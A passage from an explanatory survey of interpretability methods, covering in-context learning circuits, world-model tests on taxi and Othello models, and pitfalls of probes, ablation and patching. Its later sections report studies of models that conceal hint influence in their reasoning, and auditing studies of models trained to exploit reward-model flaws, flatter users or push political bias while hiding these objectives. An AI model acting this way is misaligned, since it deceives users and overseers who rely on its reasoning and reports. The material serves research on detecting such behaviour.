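To separate the effects of keys and values, they made pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and patched activations from one into the other. They measured the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout in Qwen3-4B, the values at the label tokens in the reader layers accounted for 86% of the effect. When they replaced one example's sentence with one of the opposite class, the log-probability difference fell by 2.87, and the keys in those layers accounted for 2.35 of this. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the difference by only 0.08.

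This shows that, when the labels are arbitrary, these models store which kind of text goes with which label and use that to answer. The random-label experiments had left this question open.

The readers also have a gate that depends on whether labels repeat in the prompt. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. It could still retrieve a label that appeared only once if other labels in the prompt repeated. Early heads detect repeated labels, and this information forms a single direction in the hidden state at the end of the prompt. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a reader with nothing to copy puts its attention on the first token of the prompt. The gate direction reduces attention to that token. Adding it to prompts without repeated labels cut one reader's attention to the first token from 0.91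 to 0.37.

Gao and Gao also trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task. The gate appeared only when the training data made it unwise to rely on labels that never repeated. They had first looked for a gate because changing the prompt showed that repetition affected accuracy. But accuracy alone couldn't have shown that the gate works by turning attention away from the first token.

The circuit also includes a group of 24 heads that act against whichever label came last, which none of the label changes had suggested. These "brakes" counteract the readers' bias toward recent examples. Switching them off nearly tripled the model's average preference for the correct label, but also made the model favor the most recent label. With the brakes on, reordering the examples left the average preference unchanged, although it made a large difference on about half of the prompts. An experimenter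 who looked only at the average would have missed the two opposing biases.

The circuit is weaker evidence about in-context learning in general, because it covers only short sentences, two classes and at most 12 examples, and details differ between models. For instance, Llama-3.2-3B has a much weaker gate than Qwen3-4B.

### Why small models seemed to ignore flipped labels

Gao and Gao also returned to Wei and colleagues' flipped labels. For each prompt they made one version with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and one with those labels exchanged. If R is the part of the model's preference that follows the examples and P is the part that follows the words' meanings, then

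preference with normal labels = R + P

preference with flipped labels = R − P

where a positive preference means that the model favors the label the examples call for. Half the sum of the two measurements gives R, and half the difference gives P. For four Qwen3 models, the results were:

| Parameters | R (examples) | P (word meaning) | Preference with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
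| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Examples with flipped labels almost triple the smallest model's odds of giving the flipped label rather than the original one. The meanings of the words cancel this out, so the model appears to ignore the examples. It still holds that larger models follow flipped labels more, as Wei and colleagues found, but their statement that small models ignore such labels has to be narrowed, at least for this family of models.

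This correction didn't require white-box access, because anyone who can get the probabilities of both labels can calculate R and P from two prompts. White-box work found that R and P depend on partly different components, and that larger models have more heads that reduce the influence of word meaning. The combined effect of these heads rises with the preference for flipped labels, but four models provide only modest evidence that the heads cause this preference.

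Wei and colleagues' conclusion about instruction training also looks less general. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B, R and P were both about 2.5 times as large as in the original, so their ratio hardly changed.

### Do instructions and examples lead to the same representation?

A prompt can specify a task with an instruction or with examples. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and the list "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago" should both lead a model to answer "Cairo" for Egypt. If the model represents the task in only one way, both prompts should produce the same internal representation.

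*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tests this question on about 50 simple tasks, mainly with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers extracted one function vector from prompts with examples and another from prompts with instructions. Adding the instruction vector while the model processed a question without examples or instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best cases, so the vector carried usable information about the task.

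For each kind of prompt, they listed the 20 heads that contributed most. The two lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Both overlaps are far more than chance would produce. The smaller models have 672 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one on average. The mechanisms are therefore partly shared, which someone who saw only the matching answers couldn't have known.

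A difference in heads doesn't prove a difference in format, because two heads can write the same information into the hidden state. More direct evidence comes from prompts with shuffled examples, where the instruction vector worked poorly and the example vector worked well. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much. In the heads on both lists, the outputs for the two kinds of prompt became more alike in later layers, so a common format might form there.

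Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method didn't find a common representation, but that they can't prove none exists. Their results count against inferring a single format from matching answers, as do the label experiments. In Yang and colleagues' models, the heads that mattered most for recognizing the usual labels mattered much less when arbitrary tokens replaced those labels, although the task was the same. Gao and Gao had to add 110 heads to their circuit for Qwen3-4B when they replaced arbitrary labels with meaningful words.

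### Planted hints

Experimenters can also add a hint about the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to one option, and compared the models' answers with their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did the same with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, using both correct and incorrect hints. *Thought Branches* (2025) summarizes these results as showing that a hint can shift a model's answers even if the reasoning never mentions it.

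Comparing the model's answers with and without the hint can show that the hint affects the answer, without relying on the model's written reasoning. But a single changed answer is weak evidence. The evidence is much more convincing if the model switches to A when the hint names A and to B when the hint names B.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) ran this fuller test on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they hinted at every option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt's formatting. The models sometimes kept their original answer and sometimes switched to the hinted option, but they rarely switched to any other. The content of the hint must therefore have influenced many of the answers.

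If the reasoning omits the hint, it leaves out one of the answer's causes. That doesn't show that the model concealed the hint, or that the steps it wrote had no effect on the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't describe everything a network computes. In some of the Llama and Gemma models they tested, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

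The result also depends on which text the experimenter reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in its reasoning 93% of the time but never in its final answers. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers from 12 open models that matched a misleading hint. In 55% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't, and this share ranged from 20% to 95% across models. The study counted any wrong answer that matched the hint as influenced by it, which would include mistakes the model would have made anyway. Still, someone who saw only the final answers would greatly underestimate how often these models acknowledge hints.

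### Tracing a hint inside the model

Mirtaheri and Belkin also looked for the hint in the hidden states, using only cases where the reasoning didn't appear to mention it. At the end of the reasoning, a probe identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. It was less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B, but still much better than guessing. The probe worked even when the model had rejected the hint, so a model can encode a hint without following it.

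Another probe predicted, before the model had written any reasoning, whether the hint would change its answer, and did about as well as a separate language model that read the complete reasoning. This could help catch such cases early, but the probe may have detected something other than the hint's influence. A model that is unsure of its answer is probably easier to sway, so a probe that detected only this uncertainty would make many correct predictions.

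Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in a study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examined how a hint affected the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a math problem too hard for it to calculate, along with an answer suggested by the user. They then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The graph showed the model working backward from the suggested answer to an intermediate result that would lead to it. For example, if the last step is to multiply by 5 and the user has suggested 4, the intermediate result has to be 0.8. In its written reasoning, the model gave the steps in the normal order, as if it had calculated them.

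As expected, when the user's suggested answer changed, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. But when asked for the square root of 64, which it could work out, the model always arrived at 8, whatever the user suggested.

Someone with only black-box access could run this part of the experiment. If changing the suggested answer from 4 to 3 also changed the written intermediate result from 0.8 to 0.6, that would be strong evidence that the model had worked backward from the hint. The graph also shows the path the hint's influence took through the network on a particular prompt.

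Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they knew what they were looking for. Their method doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, so it couldn't show why the model drew on the user's suggestion.

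## Can a model's answers show that it tracks the state of a world?

Most of the concepts discussed so far have been small, such as negation or the number of times a letter occurs in a word. Researchers also make larger claims, for example that a model trained on lists of directions has learned the map of a city. A "world" here is a set of states with rules for moving between them, like the intersections of a city and the streets that join them. A model tracks the state if it computes where a series of steps has led and uses the result to determine which steps it allows next.

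### The equivalence test

A hypothetical town has four north–south avenues and four east–west streets, all two-way. A driver starts in the southwest, at First Avenue and First Street. The routes "east, north" and "north, east" both lead to Second Avenue and Second Street. The driver's possible next moves depend only on the corner, so any continuation possible after one route is possible after the other.

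The route "east, north" ends on Second Avenue, and "east, north, east" ends on Third. The driver can go in all four directions from either corner, so a single step can't distinguish them. Two steps can, because "east, east" is possible from Second Avenue but runs off the edge of town from Third.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, makes this general. Two histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation x,

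s₁ followed by x is valid exactly when s₂ followed by x is valid

Suppose a machine with a finite number of states determines which sequences are valid. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. Histories that put the machine in the same state are equivalent, so histories that aren't equivalent need different states. One state for each group of equivalent histories is enough, because adding the same step to two equivalent histories leaves them equivalent. The smallest correct machine therefore has exactly one state per group, and for any two of its states, some continuation is valid from one but not the other.

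Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, propose a two-part test of whether a model tracks state. The first part takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The second takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows a continuation after only one of them when it is valid after only that one. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every step in it a probability above 1%. The test requires token probabilities but no access to the weights.

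An older test checks only whether the model's next step is valid. A model that identified the valid next steps perfectly after every history would also pass the equivalence test, but a nearly perfect score on the older test can be very weak evidence that a model tracks the state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a seven-column version of Connect Four in which players drop discs until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a valid move in more than 99% of states. That is the older test's blind baseline, but the same model would score zero on the second part of the equivalence test.

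### Taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on real taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

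| Training routes | Next step valid | Probe finds current intersection | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last two columns are scores out of 1. If the test had used single-step continuations, the random-walk model would have scored 1 on the first part too, instead of 0.50.

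The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen step with a random valid one. The shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced 1% of steps, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half the steps.

The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied, adding a street wherever a route used one that doesn't exist. Some streets on this map passed over others, and some were labeled northwest but headed east. When the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional slips don't explain the model's errors.

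The test is especially hard on the shortest-route models. Training on shortest routes teaches a model to give a legal but wasteful turn almost no probability, and the test counts that as an error. The test routes were also random walks, which differ from the routes these models were trained on. Neither point explains why the random-walk model failed the first part of the test half the time, but that part is strict. A pair of routes fails if any of 30 sampled continuations is allowed after one route and not the other, and a step with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other is enough to fail the pair.

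*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) doesn't use such a threshold. It tests only whether the step a model picks is always valid, by searching for sequences that make the model pick an invalid one. This is a weaker requirement, though. In the town above, a model that always went back the way it came would pass without any map.

Vafa and colleagues also tested chatbots through prompts alone, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had complete information but scored only 0.21 on the first part of the equivalence test. That score is weak evidence about how GPT-4 represents the seats, because a state failed if GPT-4 judged any of five continuations differently after two equivalent sets of clues. A model that judged each continuation correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would score about the same.

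### Orbits

Researchers can also test what a model has learned by training it on something new and seeing how it generalizes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planet positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

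The force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for formulas to describe them in five samples of solar systems and found a different one for each sample, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules instead of Newtonian mechanics. The experiment involves further training, so it can't be done through prompts alone.

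The comparison may be unfair in one respect. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path hardly does, so a model that has seen only positions may have little information about that mass. A model can also predict orbits without using forces, for example by treating them as ellipses, as Kepler did decades before Newton explained their shape.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the model's setup. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model started with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. Given a long history of positions, their transformer fitted ellipses. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. The original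 result therefore doesn't show that transformers in general can't learn the law, and we can't tell from accurate orbits alone which of the two methods a model uses.

### The board inside Othello models

Researchers have run both kinds of test on Othello models. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules. One model learned from 20 million random legal games and another from about 112,000 championship games.

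Memorization can't explain the results. The model's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time when its training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* compares the model to a crow that listens to Othello games through a window and starts calling out legal moves. The calls alone don't seem to show how the crow chooses them. Then someone finds birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the current board, and rearranging the seeds changes the crow's next call.

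Li and colleagues did the equivalent with hidden states. They trained probes to read the contents of each square, then changed the hidden states until the probe read a different disc on one square. If the model used this representation, its top predictions should have matched the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

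*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler encoding in the model trained on random games. Linear probes for "black" and "white" were about 75% accurate, but probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99.6%. Adding the corresponding vectors to the hidden states changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.10 errors per board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven other language models trained on Othello also learned the board's layout.

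For the model trained on random games, this is evidence of causal use, and the equivalence test agrees. Vafa and colleagues ran it on both of the original models:

| | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Squares misread by the best probe | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Same board, same continuations | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Different boards told apart | 1.00 | 0.27 |
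| Games still legal with 10% detours | 97% | 5% |

### How can a probe succeed and the equivalence test fail?

The probe misclassifies 9.4% of squares in the championship model, an average of about six of the 64 squares per board. A single disc can determine whether a move is legal. The equivalence test depends on the whole position, whereas the probe's score is an average over squares.

A probe also can't show that a model's output depends *only* on what the probe reads. In the random-walk taxi model, a probe found the current intersection 99% of the time, yet for half the states the model allowed different continuations depending on the route taken to reach them.

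The claim that a model tracks the state of a world covers every pair of histories that lead to the same state. A probe of the model's internals can't establish this claim through high average accuracy, because a single pair after which the model allows clearly different continuations is a counterexample. The model's behavior therefore limits what researchers can conclude from its internals.

The championship model's score of 0.00 doesn't necessarily show that it fails to track the board. The order of moves in an expert game may reveal something about the players, so a good predictor of expert moves could reasonably give different probabilities for the same board. The detours are stronger evidence of failure, because whether a move is legal doesn't depend on who is playing. A model that worked out the legal moves from an accurate board should have handled them. The championship model was also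 trained on far fewer games, so it's unclear how much of its failure is due to the kind of game.

When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true one. The models seem to have recovered enough of the board for their original task. Nanda and colleagues found that, even in the model trained on random games, the correct legal moves late in the game often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing the board representation late in the game still changed the model's moves, so the model seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

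### When choices do reveal a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable agent's choices are enough to recover a predictive model of its environment. The theorem has four main premises:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change.
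- The agent observes the current state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

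|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for n = 10, 0.075 for n = 100 and 0.024 for n = 1,000.

The extraction method is an input perturbation experiment. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30% of the time. The researcher gives it a choice of two goals for ten pushes: have the door open at most r times, or have it open more than r times. The robot's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. When r is 2, "more than 2" is the better choice (a 62% chance of success). When r is 3, "at most 3" is better (65%). An optimal robot therefore switches at r = 3, which points to a probability of about 30%. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which is why δ appears in the bound.

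Richens and colleagues also proved that no such method works for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed.

One test of the method used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth premise, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

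The theorem doesn't conflict with the taxi results. The taxi models had to work out their location from a list of directions, while the theorem assumes that the agent observes it. Most of them also failed after a few detours, so they lacked the broad competence that the theorem requires.

### Objections to the theorem

The fourth premise is very demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that if an agent is imperfect and its choices depend only on the goal and the current state, then no fixed δ below 1 holds for goals of every length. Agents with memory aren't covered by this proof. Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time, which requires competence only at goals that depend on that transition. For δ below 0.5, their bound is

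|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 ÷ [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) ÷ (1 − 2δ)

In the example above, this gives 0.037 instead of 0.075 for n = 100. An agent could therefore have an accurate model of the steps that matter for its tasks and a poor one of everything else. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) likewise notes that a policy optimal for only one reward doesn't contain full information about its environment.

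It is also debatable how much of a world model the goals in the proof require. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After the first action, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because the goals have no time limit. It only needs to get right which of two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying world.

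In the original theorem, the researcher obtains the model by giving the agent different goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that aren't told which task or environment they face, so any information they have about the world must be in their memory of what has happened.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The network's internal states produce those choices, so they must encode the world model too. A researcher can therefore use the theorem to infer encoding from behavior alone, but only for an agent known to meet the premises. To check the fourth premise, the researcher has to compare the agent's success with the best possible, which can be calculated for a small simulated world but not for most of the tasks people give to a chatbot.

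## Does looking inside find the right answer more often?

Researchers often use probes, ablations and activation patching to check conclusions drawn from a model's answers, as they did with letter counting and in-context learning. Doing so assumes that the white-box result is right, but each of these methods can also mislead, sometimes for the same reasons as an input perturbation.

### When a probe learns the property itself

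Researchers train a probe on labeled examples, so it may learn a property from the labels instead of reading it from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A random label has nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict it only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. They then calculated

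selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the largest could memorize arbitrary labels almost as well. Its 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar in addition to the identity of each word. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one ranks higher. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

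Selectivity also has a weakness, because it depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is too powerful or that the hidden states make words easy to recognize.

Newer controls, like the word-only floor in the letter-counting experiments, test for the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The study compared each probe with a control probe that could learn only the success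 rate at each position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate.

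### When removing a part changes nothing

Ablation tests whether a model uses a part of its network, but it can miss parts that matter. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this with an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock could break it alone. Someone who removed one rock at a time would conclude that neither broke the bottle, just as deleting "dreadful" or "boring" alone made both words look unimportant.

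In other cases, one part seems to take over when another fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer increased its effect. This looks like a backup switching on, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is there all along. They gave four models true and false statements, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then changed the signal from these neurons gradually and measured how much other units, mostly later in the network, contributed to the verdict. Within the normal range of signals, most of them followed a straight line:

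contribution = own effect + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal. It is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is midway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 when the signal has its value for the opposite version. Each unit has a fixed slope γ. If γ is negative, the unit counteracts the main signal, but less so as the signal weakens.

A backup that switched on only after damage would instead produce a flat line followed by a rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to three signal strengths and then tested them on strengths in between, and R² ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across the models. Of the 81 units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The evidence covers a narrow task, and the researchers chose the units because of their links to words for truth and falsity.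 Seven of ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small also followed the law on a different task.

Counterweights make an ablation easy to misread. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the right answer's lead, and a counterweight subtracts 2 in response. Removing the neuron also removes that subtraction, so the lead falls by only 3. This is the correct effect of removing the neuron from this network, but it understates the neuron's direct contribution in a normal run.

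Removal can also miss earlier steps in a computation. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. Ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, one part of a network can affect a second part that matters to the output, while having little effect on the output itself. Earlier research on the small model Pythia 70M found a feature that promotes the next item in a list, but not how the model builds that feature, because the research kept only features that affected the output. Mueller measured effects on the feature instead, and found a chain running from features for particular numbers to features for increasing sequences.

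To catch redundant causes, Mueller recommends removing parts in combination and activating parts that would normally be inactive. For example, if two rocks hit a bottle at the same time, removing either one doesn't prevent the break, but throwing one alone at an intact bottle shows that it can cause the break. Mueller also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated perfectly simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where parallel contributions usually add up and can be measured one by one.

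Not every behavior has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models distinguish living from non-living things, a concept they learn in ordinary training. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced a measure of the original behavior to below 0.1, while removing other sets of 20 did much less damage. A new search after the removal found no strong backup.

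### When a patch differs from a real change

Activation patching is the closest internal equivalent of editing a prompt. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, using Qwen3-32B and 601 pairs of multiple-choice questions. Each pair had an original question and a rewrite meant to have the same answer. They measured how far the right answer's logit was above the highest wrong answer's.

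Replacing the whole question with its rewrite changed this lead by an average of 1.145 in either direction. Copying only the final token's hidden state at layer 54 of 64 from the rewritten question's run into the original's changed it by an average of 0.900. Hu and colleagues also compared the two effects pair by pair and found an average difference of 0.394, which is about a third of the effect of replacing the whole question and larger than the gap between the two averages. The patch leaves all the other tokens unchanged from the original question, and the last ten layers can still use them.

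Just as deleting words can create an unnatural input, a patch can create a hidden state that no prompt would produce. Suppose a model's natural states all lie on a circle centered at (0, 0), and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of the second point into the first point gives (0, 0), which is not on the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that swapping single coordinates eventually produces unnatural states for most shapes that the natural states could form. It also finds unnatural states with three popular methods of intervention.

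An unnatural state isn't always harmful, but it can give the expected output for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites research in which a patch worked through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Other researchers dispute how often this happens. The paper also cites a result about tests that make matching changes inside a network and a simple algorithm, then compare the two. If the translation between them is flexible enough, any network can match any algorithm, so a perfect match is evidence only if the researcher limits the translations allowed.

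*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch identifies a sufficient way to control the behavior. Even when the patched state is natural, this doesn't show that the model needs the patched part, or that no other part could control the behavior. Patching in both directions helps by testing whether a part from a working run restores the behavior and whether a part from a corrupted run destroys it.

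### When several circuits fit

Many researchers summarize their findings as a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces a behavior by itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria identify only one circuit and only one explanation of it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit.

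The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit could be validly interpreted as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables when they changed the network's internal values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

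When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks, so a language model, which has to do thousands of things, might have fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but say that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger models has to show why.

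Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in real language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". They searched for circuits separately with common and rare tokens, and the circuits they found looked different, as if the models had specialized mechanisms for each.

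But connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search had apparently selected different parts of one redundant mechanism. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different parts of the network, and the same procedure detected a difference.

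This is reassuring about circuits that differ only in their wiring, but it doesn't resolve the harder problem in the XOR network, where one circuit could fit several incompatible algorithms.

When a probe disagrees with a model's answers, the probe may be wrong. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers need models for which they already know the right answer.

### An auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of this kind. One group of researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One flaw was that reward models give high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even one for an omelette. The group then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, and it developed a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly according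 to the documents. The group also trained it not to reveal this tendency.

Four other teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the hidden objective. The team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data. The successful teams made their breakthrough by finding the documents about reward models in the training data, so we can't tell from this result how much access to the weights contributed. Anthropic also advises against drawing strong conclusions from a single experiment with four teams.

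The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI that might have concerning behaviors, then searched the active features until they found one that was most active on documents about the flaws. A plain semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the documents equally well from the same sentence without using the model's hidden states. Anthropic had initially thought that the autoencoder method extracted concealed knowledge from the model.

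In another case, the researchers wanted to know why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Semantic search failed because searching the training data with the recipe returned only other recipes. The sparse autoencoder showed that features for reward-model flaws were active while the model wrote the recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they contributed to the model adding chocolate. This is evidence of causal use, which the recipe alone can't provide. Someone with only black-box access could have tested this explanation by telling the model that reward models now penalize chocolate and checking whether its recipes changed, but they would have had to think of the explanation first.

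### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead of human teams, which let them repeat the test thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to reveal it. These combinations gave four models per behavior, or 56 in total.

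The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, writing the user's side, or continuing a reply the investigator began | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three methods, with another model generating varied prompts | 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% |
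| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

When they announced the benchmark in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues had put the success rate for conversation alone at about 37%.

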